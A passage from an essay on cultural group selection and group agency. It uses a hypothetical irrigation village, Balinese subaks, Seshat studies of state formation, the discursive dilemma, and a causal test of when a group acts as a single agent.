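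Westbank's farmers may also miss details they can't see from across the river. For example, they may not know that the watchman comes from a family with no land on the canal and so has no reason to cheat. Settlers founding a daughter village would pass on such details more reliably, because they have lived with the system.

### What a society can learn without offspring

A society that grows without reproducing can still improve its parts. A kingdom that spreads over a plain may contain 200 villages that compete and copy each other's water systems, which could refine village customs a great deal. But the kingdom has only one tax system, so competition among its villages does not compare different versions of it. Selection could refine the tax system only if there were many kingdoms.

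Officials can also try a new tax in one province and keep it if they like the result, which requires no selection between kingdoms. Lewens argues that selection on culture isn't necessary to explain cultural adaptation, and he uses a case study to show how much people's own agency contributes. Sterelny gives a similar role to ordinary learning, in which people combine what several others have shown them with what they find out for themselves.

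If people think before they change a rule, perhaps one change in five helps, instead of the one in fifty assumed earlier. A single village would then expect an improvement after five generations rather than fifty, and perhaps sooner, since villagers can drop a bad rule after one harvest. The fishermen at Alanya needed only about ten years to improve their rules.

Growth and learning together can produce a complicated institution, even if growth alone would take very long. An intricate and useful institution is therefore not by itself evidence that groups competed and reproduced, because a few clever people and a century of adjustments might have produced it.

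However, learning improves an institution by the learners' standards. Officials who try out taxes may keep the one that makes them rich, even if it leaves the kingdom too poor to defend itself. They may also miss any effect that takes eighty years to appear. Selection between kingdoms would act on these effects even if nobody noticed them, but only slowly, and only if there were enough kingdoms.

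The two processes probably work together, with people proposing changes and competition removing some of the worst results. A society with few rivals and no offspring could then develop elaborate institutions that suit its rulers very well but are not adaptations of the society.

### Counting daughter societies

McShea says his judgements are impressionistic and describes the data that would test them. To find out how sharply human groups are bounded, researchers would have to map who interacts with whom and compare the pattern with that of cells in a body. To assess the division of labour, they would need to measure how permanent people's roles are. To look for lost parts, they would count parts, and behaviours if possible, in different human societies and in related species.

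To judge how well societies reproduce, researchers would need the rates at which societies last, grow and produce daughter societies, and the same rates for organisms that have gone through an evolutionary transition. They would first have to decide where growth ends and reproduction begins. When British settlers founded colonies in Australia, Britain was arguably growing. By the time Australia governed itself, Britain had arguably reproduced, but nobody could say exactly when.

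The New Guinea study is a useful start because it estimates how often clans disappear. To work out how fast clans could accumulate adaptations, we would also need to know how many daughter clans the surviving clans produced, and how much more those daughters resembled their parent clans than they resembled neighboring clans.

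## Where organized group traits come from

Researchers could count daughter clans to learn how much opportunity selection had to produce an organized group. They still wouldn't know whether selection had produced it, because groups can also become organized in other ways.

### Traits that no member has

In *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, Paul Smaldino (2014) argues that many of the properties that give one group an advantage over another exist only in the way the group is organized. He argues that most work on cultural evolution has overlooked these properties by focusing on how common a trait is in each group, where the trait is something one person can hold and another can copy, such as a rule against stealing water.

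His emergent group-level traits require members who do different things and an organization that coordinates their work. Suppose a flood breaks Eastbank's canal and the village sends twelve people to repair it. Two close the sluices upstream, one watches the water, eight dig and one carries food. If all twelve dug, nobody would close the sluices and they would be working in a torrent. If the same people swapped jobs at random, the repair might also fail, even though their skills would be the same. Price's equation describes a group only by the average trait of its members, and that average doesn't capture how well the crew is organized.

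Smaldino thinks the study of cooperation has the same blind spot. In the usual models, cooperators are interchangeable, but a household with a jammed sluice needs the neighbour who can mend sluices. He concludes that competition between groups can select for how a group is organized, unlike selection in traditional multilevel theory, where groups differ in how many members have some individual trait.

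Several commentators on Smaldino's article disputed how much of this was new. In *Group-level traits can be studied with standard evolutionary theory*, Thom Scott-Phillips and Thomas Dickins replied that orthodox theory, which works with genes and individuals, already explains a good deal about such traits. They thought he should have considered research on individual differences and on how people's minds reshape the ideas they pass on.

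In *Cultural evolution and emergent group-level traits through social heterosis*, Nonacs and Kapheim (2014) point to biologists' theories of why genetic diversity persists. Under social heterosis, members of a mixed group do better than members of a uniform one. Suppose people are either bold or careful and work in random pairs. Members of a mixed pair earn 10 each, and members of a matched pair earn 8 each. If a share x of the population is bold, the average bold person earns 10 − 2x and the average careful person earns 8 + 2x. The rarer type always earns more, so both types persist, and explaining this requires no new unit of selection.

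This explains why a village would contain both careful and bold people, but not why the careful ones keep the tally of fines while the bold ones check the sluices at night. Smaldino's claim is mainly about that kind of arrangement.

Another complaint was that "emergent" is unclear, and Smaldino defended the term in his reply, *Group-level traits emerge*. The term is harmless if it means only that the trait can't be defined for one person alone, as with a division of labour. But it would be wrong about the canal crew if it meant that the members' behaviour couldn't explain the trait, because a full account of what each of the twelve did, and when, would explain the repair.

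On the harmless reading, though, calling a trait emergent doesn't explain how it arose. Traffic jams are emergent, since a single car can't have one, but nobody thinks competition between roads produced them. Smaldino seems right that groups have organized traits and that competition could select them, but it is harder to establish how often it has done so.

### Cultures compared with species

The boldest answer is that cultural group selection has produced organized group traits nearly everywhere. Wilson (2013), in *Human Cultures are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level*, compares cultures to species. Biologists have to test each of a water strider's traits separately, such as its water-repellent feet, but they can assume the whole animal is well adapted because otherwise it wouldn't exist. Wilson thinks the same holds for an Arctic culture, whose members need kayaks, warm clothing, shelters,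 ways of navigating and rules for dealing with one another.

That is a good argument for adaptation, but it doesn't establish the level at which the adaptation occurs. A parka keeps its wearer warm whatever happens to the rest of the camp. The sociologist Stephen Sanderson says in a commentary on the article that nobody in the Arctic would be foolish enough to try to survive alone, so self-interest explains the cooperation too.

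Wilson gives a historical argument that cultures are adapted mainly at the group level. He says early humans could accumulate culture only after they had learned to suppress bullies, which left the success of the group as the main way for anyone to succeed. He concludes that the capacity for culture is a group adaptation, and that this is why cultures are adapted mainly at the group level. The last step is doubtful, because a capacity that is a group adaptation can be used in ways that are not. Language may have evolved because it helped groups cooperate, but a swindler can use it to cheat people in his own town.

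His evidence about religion is more specific. In an earlier study he drew religions at random from an encyclopedia, to avoid picking convenient examples, and found that most were concerned with practical matters such as who belongs to the group and how members should treat each other. He also describes how William Miller, a farmer in New York State, persuaded thousands of people in the nineteenth century that Christ was about to return. Miller's followers made decisions that helped neither themselves nor their communities, and the movement collapsed when the predicted day passed. One of the splinter groups became Seventh-day Adventism, which kept the belief that Christ would return soon but added healthy eating, schools and hospitals. It is now among the fastest-growing religions in the world.

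The Adventists look like a case of variation followed by the success of the better-organized group. But the leaders of the splinter groups changed their beliefs deliberately, so part of the improvement came before any selection. A religion can also disappear without losing to a rival. Michael Hochberg and Harvey Whitehouse note in another commentary that members may leave when belonging is no longer worth the trouble.

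Wilson also relies on experiments in which people shared more money after unscrambling sentences that contained religious words. This evidence is now weaker, because in 2015 Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated one such experiment with a much larger sample and found no effect.

The biologist Mark Pagel objects that traits can help groups without being adaptive "at the group level". If two people achieve more than twice as much by helping each other as each could alone, their helpfulness is enlightened self-interest. People also help because a good reputation brings favours in return. Wilson answers that Pagel has described group selection without noticing. The two helpers do equally well, so the only difference in success is between pairs that cooperate and people who don't.

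This is correct as an accounting of differences in success. But the two people could have agreed to help each other because they saw that both would gain, without any pair having outcompeted another. Wilson's method identifies where the differences in success lie, but explaining the arrangement's origin requires knowing whether those differences are why people have it. So Wilson can count Pagel as an ally only by making a weaker claim than the title of his article suggests.

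In a commentary, Matthew Zefferman explains why war is an awkward example of a group adaptation, even though it seems like the best candidate because fighters take large risks and their groups may win land. Suppose that groups contest a prize worth 4 points, and that the loser of a fight loses 10 points. Two warlike groups then get −3 each on average, a warlike group takes the whole 4 from a peaceful one, and two peaceful groups share it. Warlike groups do better than peaceful ones until they make up 40% of all groups. By then, competition between groups has spread war but left the average group with 1.2, when it would get 2 if every group were peaceful.

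### War and the growth of states

War might still have made groups better organized, and historical and archaeological evidence can help test this. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) investigated what predicts growth in societies' size, levels of hierarchy and specialization of government. They used Seshat, a databank of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies, recorded in a standard form.

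Their method, in simplified form, is a regression that runs forward in time:

Y_i,t+1 = a + b Y_i,t + g X_i,t + N_i,t + L_i,t + ε

Y_i,t is the complexity of the society in region i in century t, and X_i,t is a possible cause, such as the productivity of farming. N_i,t and L_i,t represent the influence of nearby societies and of societies with related languages, because neighbours and relatives may resemble each other for other reasons. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. If g is clearly above zero, X in one century helps predict complexity in the next, even when the society's earlier complexity is already known.

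Turchin and colleagues tested 17 possible causes of complex societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. They took the causes from theories that emphasize the provision of public goods, class struggle or war. The best-supported combination was productive agriculture and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

Large states can support more cavalry, so state size might influence cavalry use rather than the reverse. The time lag in the equation partly guards against this problem. In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin and colleagues also found that the size and government of individual states were weak predictors of their military technology. World population, links between regions and breakthroughs such as horse riding predicted it much better.

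In 2019 Whitehouse and colleagues used the databank to argue in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralizing gods. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on treating missing evidence as evidence that the belief was absent, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper. The 2022 study may not share that fault, and iron is more likely to survive in the ground than evidence of beliefs. But records of early governments are also patchy, so anyone who uses the databank has to decide how to treat missing evidence.

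Even if the statistics are right, they don't show how war led to organization. Badly organized states may have lost wars and vanished, which would be selection between groups. Or a king who saw horsemen on his border may have understood the danger and responded by appointing tax collectors and building up an army. Cavalry may also have helped rulers control their own subjects. Any of these would make military technology in one century predict bureaucracy in the next.

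Sanderson would explain these traits in terms of rulers. He thinks conquest happens because the most powerful members of a society want the spoils, which they mostly keep, and that many of their soldiers have no choice about fighting. Wilson rightly replies that this confuses motives with effects, since a state can outcompete its neighbours as thoroughly under a greedy king as under a generous one. But if states are as Sanderson describes, competition between them would favour whatever helps a state survive and expand, which may include efficient ways of exploiting most of its people.

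To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to track whether individual states with simpler governments fell more often than their equally large neighbours. Turchin and colleagues measured changes in complexity by region, but a region can become more complex by conquest or by reform.

### Planting together without a planner

The rival explanation is worked out in more detail for Bali. Members of a subak, a Balinese irrigation association, protect their rice from pests by planting at the same time, but it isn't obvious why upstream farmers would give up the water this requires.

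Stephen Lansing and John Miller (2005), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, treat this as a game between two farmers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full harvest is worth 10. If the farmers plant at different times, pests reduce each harvest by 5. If they plant at the same time, a water shortage reduces the downstream farmer's harvest by 6. Planting at the same time then gives the upstream farmer 10 and the downstream farmer 4, while planting at different times gives them 5 each. The downstream farmer will therefore plant at a different time, and pests will move back and forth between the fields.

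The upstream farmer can prevent this by sharing. If he gives up water worth 2 to him, and this halves the downstream farmer's loss, they get 8 and 7, and both do better than they would by planting apart. Pests give the downstream farmer a way to hurt his neighbour, which makes up for his weak position on the canal. When researchers asked Balinese farmers which problem worried them more, upstream farmers tended to name pests and downstream farmers tended to name water, as the game predicts.

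Two farmers can strike a bargain, but a watershed has thousands. Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, simulated a grid of fields in which each farmer copies the planting schedule of whichever neighbour had the best harvest. The idea is easy to see in a cruder version. Let p be the share of adjacent fields that follow the same schedule as a given field, and w the share of all fields in the watershed that do. The harvest is

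H = 10 − 4(1 − p) − 4w

where the first loss is due to pests and the second to water shortage. If the whole watershed follows one schedule, every harvest is 6. If half the fields follow each of two schedules and are scattered at random, the average harvest is also 6. But if the two schedules form two solid blocks, nearly every field yields 8, because pests have nowhere nearby to go and only half the watershed needs water at once.

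Copying tends to preserve such blocks. A field that doesn't match the block around it yields 4, while the fields next to it yield about 7. Its farmer sees his neighbors' better rice and switches to match them. He doesn't need to have a plan for the watershed or know that the blocks exist.

In the full model, patch sizes follow a power law, which means roughly that there are many small patches and a few huge ones, with the number falling by a constant factor each time the size doubles. Satellite images of Balinese terraces show a similar pattern. This supports the model but doesn't confirm it, since many processes can produce power laws. The model also fits the crop losses of the 1970s, when farmers gave up the old schedules.

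In the older simulation by Lansing and James Kremer, whole subaks copied the neighbouring subak with the best harvest. By the definition used for copying between villages, this is a mild form of cultural group selection among subaks. But the orderly pattern belongs to the watershed as a whole, and the simulation had no rival watershed. In the 2017 model, farmers copy other farmers, so groups don't compete at all, and the pattern still appears. This clearly shows that useful order in a group needn't come from selection among groups of that kind.

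The models, however, leave out fines, temples, meetings and water theft. They explain how planting could become coordinated, assuming farmers keep to their schedules. The institutions that enforce those schedules might still have spread because subaks without them broke up, or because settlers carried them downstream to new villages.

### Designers, bargainers and satisfied customers

Sometimes people design a group's organization. In 508 BC the politician Cleisthenes divided the citizens of Athens into ten new tribes, each made up of districts from the city, the coast and the inland region. Each tribe supplied a regiment for the army and fifty members of the council. This is a clear example of an organized group trait, with differentiated parts that fit together, and it didn't require a long series of gradual improvements.

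Defenders of group selection accept that people change their institutions to suit their preferences. Wilson quotes a report by participants at a conference on cultural evolution, which says that democracies and juries may have begun this way. The report adds that past competition between groups may have shaped those preferences, such as a liking for fairness, and that in the long run the institutions last only if the groups that have them do better than others.

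These additions explain less than they seem to. A taste for fairness may explain why people wanted juries, but not why a jury has twelve members or who may challenge a juror. And if competition only removes institutions that fail badly, the surviving ones work as they do because of the people who designed them. Selection would explain more if there had been many rounds of competition in which small differences between institutions decided which groups did well.

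Cleisthenes, too, stood to gain from his reforms. According to Herodotus, he was losing a struggle for power and brought the common people over to his side. In *Self-interest and the design of rules* (2017), Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki build a general theory on motives like his. They propose that people try to enforce the rules that suit them, and that a society's resulting rules reflect how much power each party has to enforce its wishes.

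This can easily produce rules that help the whole group. Nearly everyone in Eastbank loses when someone steals water, so nearly everyone is willing to help punish a thief, and the village gets a useful rule even though nobody was trying to benefit the village. Where interests differ, the theory predicts a rule that suits the stronger side. If the upstream families could overpower everyone else, they would probably insist on drawing water first, even in a year when the village as a whole would harvest more if the far fields got water first.

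Singh's later paper, *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (2022), describes a broader process in which people keep practices that seem to serve their goals and drop those that don't. As people pass on what seems best, practices become more convincing over generations. Singh uses this process to explain both good tools and magic. People who fish can see the same day whether a new hook works better. It is harder to test whether a ceremony brings rain, so ceremonies evolve towards whatever people find plausible.

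The same process can produce customs that help a group, because people often want their neighbours to behave better. Singh has studied the Mentawai of Siberut Island in Indonesia, who believe that a water spirit attacks people who fail to share meat. Wilson would probably say this belief spread because groups that held it cooperated more. On Singh's account, it could equally have spread because people wanted their share of the meat and found the story believable.

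How well people can improve their group's arrangements depends on how easily they can see the effects. The villagers who repaired the canal can compare this year's crew with last year's and keep the better arrangement. They would find it much harder to tell whether their marriage rules make the village more peaceful over a century.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Each of these processes can produce useful arrangements, but they leave different traces.

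| Source of the arrangement | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Selection between groups | Groups differed first. Those without the arrangement then failed, shrank or copied others more often, and new groups inherited it from their parent groups |
| Deliberate design | Somebody decided on it, and its details fit what the designers knew and wanted |
| Bargaining | The rule changes when the balance of power inside the group changes, even if no group has gained on another |
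| Keeping what seems to work | Convincing practices last even when they are useless, and people drop useful ones whose benefits they can't see |

The strongest evidence for group selection would be arrangements that help a group in ways its members don't understand, or that help it at the expense of the people with the power to change them. People designing or bargaining over arrangements would have had little reason to produce either kind. A single example could be luck, so researchers would need to find the same arrangement succeeding in many groups. But if villages on remote islands with no rivals organize their water use as elaborately as villages in a crowded valley, competition between villages can't be the main reason for that organization.

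Hochberg and Whitehouse suggest studying groups whose early history is documented, such as new religious movements. They would ask how the groups that survived differed from those that didn't, whether successful groups founded daughter groups, and how faithfully the daughter groups inherited the traits of their parent groups.

In a commentary on Wilson's article, Joseph Bulbulia and colleagues describe two studies that begin to answer the question about inheritance. In one, Luke Matthews recorded 64 features of Christian denominations, such as whether they anoint the sick, and placed them on the known family tree of the churches. The features changed fastest around the times when churches split, perhaps because each side wanted to distinguish itself from the other. This is evidence against faithful inheritance, because a new church departs from its parent just when it is founded.

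The other study, by Matthews and colleagues, covered 18 Anabaptist groups of the sixteenth century and 47 of their leaders. Ancestry better predicted a group's attitude to violence, while contacts between leaders better predicted its theology. So a church could inherit one trait from its parent church and adopt another through its leaders' contacts. Selection among churches could have acted more easily on the attitude to violence than on theology, but showing that it did would still require checking whether churches with one attitude outlasted the others.

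## What makes a group an agent

If researchers showed that churches with a particular attitude to violence had outlasted churches with other attitudes over many generations, that attitude would be a good candidate for a group adaptation. But it wouldn't follow that any church had goals of its own.

Philosophers have two main accounts of what a group would need to be an agent. Samir Okasha, starting from evolution, requires that all of the group's traits serve one overall goal. Christian List and Philip Pettit, starting from decision-making, require that the group form beliefs and goals and act on them coherently. A group can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

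### Traits that serve one goal

Biologists often talk about animals as if they had reasons, saying for example that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, says that the bee's nervous system is too simple for her to really want anything, and that her "goal" is shorthand for the evolutionary function of what she does.

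He still finds the shorthand useful, because a goal belongs to the whole animal, whereas a function belongs to a single trait. A stag's antlers have a function, but only the stag can be trying to do something. Anyone who describes the stag this way assumes that its antlers, legs and courtship all work towards the same end.

Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. An organism has it when its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, fitness. The traits must have "complementary rather than antagonistic functions" (Okasha's 2018 book, quoted in Veit 2021, *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*).

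The condition sometimes fails. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying a Y chromosome, so these males make far fewer working sperm. The genes spread because they help the X chromosome, although they don't help the fly. A biologist who assumes that everything about the fly serves its reproduction will misunderstand its sperm. The condition also fails in an ant infected with a liver fluke. The ant forages normally by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws on the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle.

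Such cases are exceptions because organisms have ways of preventing internal conflict. Each copy of a gene normally has the same chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Mitochondria usually come from only one parent, so different lines don't compete inside the same body. As a result, what is good for one of an animal's genes is usually good for the others.

Most groups have nothing comparable. In *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, Strassmann and Queller (2007) write that groups of organisms can also be complex, but usually because their members are working at cross-purposes. They consider social insects the most obvious exception. According to Birch's (2019) review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts groups as agents only in the rare cases where something suppresses selection within the group. An animal's body, which is a group of cells, meets this condition, and the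 most advanced insect colonies may too. Gardner and Grafen set a similar condition for treating a group as maximizing its own success.

Eastbank would probably fail, because its weddings are costly and some of its customs require its young men to be in two places at once. Each custom may have a good explanation, but a biologist who wanted to say what Eastbank is trying to achieve would have to ignore some of these customs.

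The philosopher Robert A. Wilson, another reviewer of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, points out that people have many conflicting aims and we still treat them as agents. He argues that if unity comes in degrees, we can't use it to decide exactly when to stop treating something as an agent. That seems right, but the condition is still useful as a warning. For example, anyone who assumes that Eastbank's customs all serve the village will predict its water rules well but its weddings badly.

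Birch objects on different grounds that the parts of a watch all serve one purpose, yet nobody thinks of a watch as an agent. He suggests that people think of an organism as an agent because it also behaves flexibly, so that it faces something like a choice. A village's customs could all fit together and still not help the village adjust when conditions change, such as when a river shifts course.

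### Beliefs, goals and a way to act on them

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List treats the ability to act on beliefs as central to agency. On his account, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like things to be, and it can act on the two together. His example is that he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

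A village could meet these conditions without any collective consciousness. Suppose Eastbank's council has recorded in its minutes that the dam is cracked. It also has a standing resolution to get water to the far fields in the dry season, and a foreman with money to hire diggers. If the council hires diggers because of the minutes and the resolution, the village has something that works like a belief, something that works like a goal, and a way to act on both.

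List thinks such agents are real for the same kind of reason that physicists think gravity is real. We best explain the behaviour of firms, courts and states by treating them as agents, and this gives us a provisional reason to believe that they are. Bitter disagreement among members about what the group should do doesn't count against the group's agency, as long as we can't explain its overall behaviour without treating it as an agent.

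The philosopher Peter French located a corporation's agency in its decision structure, meaning its organization chart and decision-making rules. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, contrasts this view with that of Manuel Velasquez, who replied that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. Velasquez argued that intentions literally exist in people's conscious minds, while a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

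List and Pettit's best-known argument that a group's beliefs are more than a summary of its members' beliefs comes from a problem with voting. If a group's beliefs were only a summary, Velasquez's view would be hard to reject.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the miller, the potter and the smith make up Eastbank's council. They have to decide whether the dam is cracked (P), whether the village has enough clay to mend it (Q), and whether both are true. They have agreed to repair the dam if and only if both are true.

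| | P: the dam is cracked | Q: there is enough clay | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | yes | yes | yes |
| Potter | yes | no | no |
| Smith | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three members is consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. If the council acts on all three votes, it will warn the families downstream about the crack, cancel its order for more clay, and then refuse to start the repair.

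This pattern needn't be rare. There are four consistent sets of opinions about P and Q. If each member is equally likely to hold any of them, a group of three will produce it 6 times in 64, or about 9% of the time. In a very large group, the figure approaches 25%.

Courts face the same problem. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges deciding on a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the defendant was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground.

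List and Pettit proved that if a voting procedure treats all members alike and all propositions alike, and settles each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, then some combination of members' opinions will leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete views.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. Under a premise-based procedure, Eastbank's council votes only on P and on Q, and derives its other views from those votes. It accepts both, so it has to accept "P and Q" and mend the dam. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on "P and Q", rejects it, and takes no official view on P or Q separately. The council could also let the miller decide everything, which would keep its views consistent.

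The premise-based procedure commits the council to a view that two of its three members reject, and it can even commit the council to one that all three reject. Suppose there is a third premise, R, that the rain will hold off until the work is done, and that each member doubts a different premise. Each premise still passes by two votes to one, so the council starts a repair that none of its members believes can succeed.

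Someone who asked the members privately whether the repair could succeed would then wrongly predict what the council will do next. To predict that correctly, we need the council's record of past votes and its rule for combining them. The council's view still depends entirely on its members, since it would change if enough of them voted differently. But it depends on their opinions about several questions, so we can't work it out by counting their opinions on just one.

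*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests empirically whether the dilemma commits social scientists to group minds. It finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the theory bears on how to design institutions rather than on what exists. This fits the dam case in one way, because all three members may agree that the council is bound by its votes, even though two of them would privately decide otherwise. Whether to call the result the council's belief is then partly a matter of words, but there is a real difference between the council's decision and a head count.

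Members can also undermine the procedure by voting strategically. Suppose the potter wants to stop the repair and knows that his honest votes will let it go ahead. If he joins the smith in voting that the dam is sound, they have a majority and the repair does not go ahead. The council's official view is then that the dam has no crack, although two of its three members think it does, and nobody warns the families downstream. We can explain the council's belief only by looking at what the potter wanted. So competition among members can undermine a group's agency in List and Pettit's sense too, even when the group has a good procedure.

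### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as an agent if a model with one rational decision-maker correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if someone interfered with it. This definition avoids the argument about whether groups have minds.

Their test compares two models. The detailed model includes every member's decision and the rule that produces it. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent. Comparing them requires two translations. The first, τ, turns detailed outcomes into group outcomes, such as forty harvests into one total. The second, ω, turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. For example, if a tax makes each household care less about its harvest, ω determines how much less the village, modeled as a single agent, cares.

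The simple model passes if, for every change y that ω can translate,

P(τ(V) after y in the detailed model) = P(V* after ω(y) in the simple model)

V stands for what happens in the detailed model and V* for what happens in the simple one. On the left, we make the change, let all the members respond, and summarize the result. On the right, we first translate the change into the simple model, then let the single agent respond. Both sides must give the same probabilities. If the members could reach several different stable outcomes, the simple model must allow the same ones.

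The decision-maker in the simple model must also be rational, which usually means that in every situation it does whatever maximizes some measure of utility. If any measure counted, even a stone would qualify, because it maximizes a utility that is always zero. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it acts differently in at least two situations. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' decision rules never respond to anything. An example would be households that follow the same water calendar no matter how it affects their crops.

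Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a machine-learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic's only task is to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's only task is to pick the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one action leads to a green state 30% of the time and another does so 80% of the time, and the system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the green state and 0.1 otherwise. The critic will predict 0.34 for the first action and 0.74 for the second, so the actor picks the second. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.66 and 0.26, so the actor picks the first. Neither part has reward as its goal, but together they choose the action with the highest expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid simple model of the pair.

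Members with identical goals don't always form a group agent. Suppose that two work parties have to meet at the same sluice. Meeting at the upper one is worth 2 to each party, meeting at the lower one is worth 1 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each party expects the other at the lower sluice, neither gains by going to the upper one alone, so both may keep meeting at the worse place. A single agent in charge of both parties would always send them to the upper sluice, so the simple model fails. As with the wasps that never evolved guards and foragers, removing the conflict between members doesn't by itself coordinate them. The model would fit if each party chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice, so the result depends on how the members reason.

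The test can also measure degrees of agency. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and checked how well a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. When each country adopted the median vote, the model's errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that assumed nothing would change. Under an idealized scheme with payments that made honesty worthwhile, they were 95% smaller. When each country picked a citizen at random and followed that person's wishes, the model's errors were 9% larger than the baseline's.

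The test can be hard to interpret, as with that last figure. A country ruled by a random citizen acts on coherent goals, but the goals differ each time. And because the researchers had to train a neural network to find ω, a poor prediction may mean only that they haven't found the right one. The simulation was a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism.

The models describe stable outcomes, so they don't cover groups whose members are still learning or keep cycling through the same behaviours. Researchers also have to decide which changes to test and how much error to allow. Because the test concerns only behaviour, a group could pass it without having anything like the representations List describes. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a theorem that rules out collective agency in some cases, but they leave to future work a general theory of when it will appear.

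### Four groups

The accounts are easier to compare on groups that differ both in their history and in how they make decisions.

| Group | Did selection between groups shape what it does? | Does it decide as a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Forty households with water turns but no council | yes, by assumption | no |
| A committee set up on Monday | no | yes |
| A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site | very likely | yes, in a limited way |
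| A crowd | no | no |

Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test for goals in animals. Under this test, a rat presses a lever in order to get food only if it stops pressing when the food loses its value. If it keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit.

Suppose instead that Eastbank has no council, and that its water turns spread only because villages with them did better. The households now switch from rice to date palms, which need much less water in late summer. Each household will probably keep to its turn for as long as its neighbours fine anyone who doesn't, whereas a village with a goal that the turns served would drop the late-summer turns as pointless. A village that needed different rules might get them, but only after many quarrels between individuals or after villages with the old rules had failed. List likewise says that when villagers cooperate to provide a public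 good, the agents are still the individual villagers.

Okasha's account excludes Eastbank because its weddings and other customs serve different ends. The lack of a council doesn't exclude it, since he allows biologists to treat even a cactus as an agent with a strategy for keeping its enemies away. If every one of Eastbank's customs had evolved because it helped the village, Eastbank would have unity of purpose even though it couldn't make decisions.

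A committee, by contrast, can pass Dickinson's test without being a group adaptation. Suppose a governor appoints five strangers to distribute grain after a flood and gives them a charter, a budget and a rule for reconciling their votes. Within days, they have judged which villages are hungriest and sent out the carts. If the governor then tells them to spend the money on rebuilding instead, they will stop buying grain and start buying timber, so they pass the test easily. This committee didn't need selection among earlier relief committees to work, so it isn't a group adaptation, though its voting rule might be a copy of one that spread because it helped other committees.

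A honeybee swarm combines selection with group decisions. When a colony splits, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. A scout who finds one returns and dances to show the others where it is, and she dances longer for a better hollow. Other scouts visit the site and, if they like it, dance for it too. Once enough scouts have gathered at one hollow, they rouse the cluster, and it flies there.

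No bee needs to compare all the sites. Suppose that each scout from a good hollow recruits two others before she stops dancing, and each scout from a mediocre one recruits one. If both sites start with a single scout, after five rounds 32 scouts will support the good hollow and one will support the mediocre hollow. The number of scouts at each site works as the swarm's estimate of how good that site is. If a branch falls and blocks the best hollow, scouts stop dancing for it and the swarm can move to the next best.

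The bees have little reason to mislead each other, since a scout who promoted a bad hollow would have to live in it too. They can still conflict over who lays eggs, the problem that limits Twyman and Gardner's theorem, but this hardly affects the choice of a nest. So a group may be close to a single agent for one kind of decision and not for others.

A crowd usually meets neither standard. List gives the example of the pedestrians who happen to be on a street. Treating them as one agent doesn't explain their behaviour any better. A shared aim isn't enough either. If a theatre catches fire, everyone in the audience wants everyone to get out, but they may still jam one door while another is empty. If an usher takes charge and sends each row to a different door, the crowd can become something like an agent within a minute, without any evolution. Fourie reports that the philosopher Virginia Held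 drew a similar line, arguing that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible but a collective with a decision procedure can.

### Does competition make groups coherent?

There is a plausible argument that it should. If Eastbank's council admits that the dam is cracked, cancels the clay and refuses the repair, the next flood may destroy the village. Westbank, whose headman orders the dam there mended, will survive and found daughter villages.

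But in this story competition favours rule by a headman. A headman's decisions are coherent because only one person makes them, and this kind of rule could spread as easily as a clever procedure for combining votes. The resulting villages would act consistently, perhaps in pursuit of whatever their headmen wanted.

Competition also favors coherence only when it leads to success. Suppose that each member of Eastbank's council judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the dam is cracked and there is enough clay, a premise-based council will correctly order the repair 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a council that votes only on the conclusion. If the dam is cracked but there is too little clay, the premise-based council will correctly hold off 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the conclusion-based council. Villages with frequent floods would do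 better with the premise-based procedure. Where a failed repair does more harm than a missed one, the conclusion-based procedure might do better, even though it leaves the council with no official view on whether the dam is cracked.

The Gebusi declined in competition with neighbours who were better able to settle disputes. Of the cases in earlier sections, this is the clearest sign that competition can favour groups with a way of reaching decisions. But the Turkana send hundreds of men on raids without any central authority, so a group can compete successfully without much of a government.

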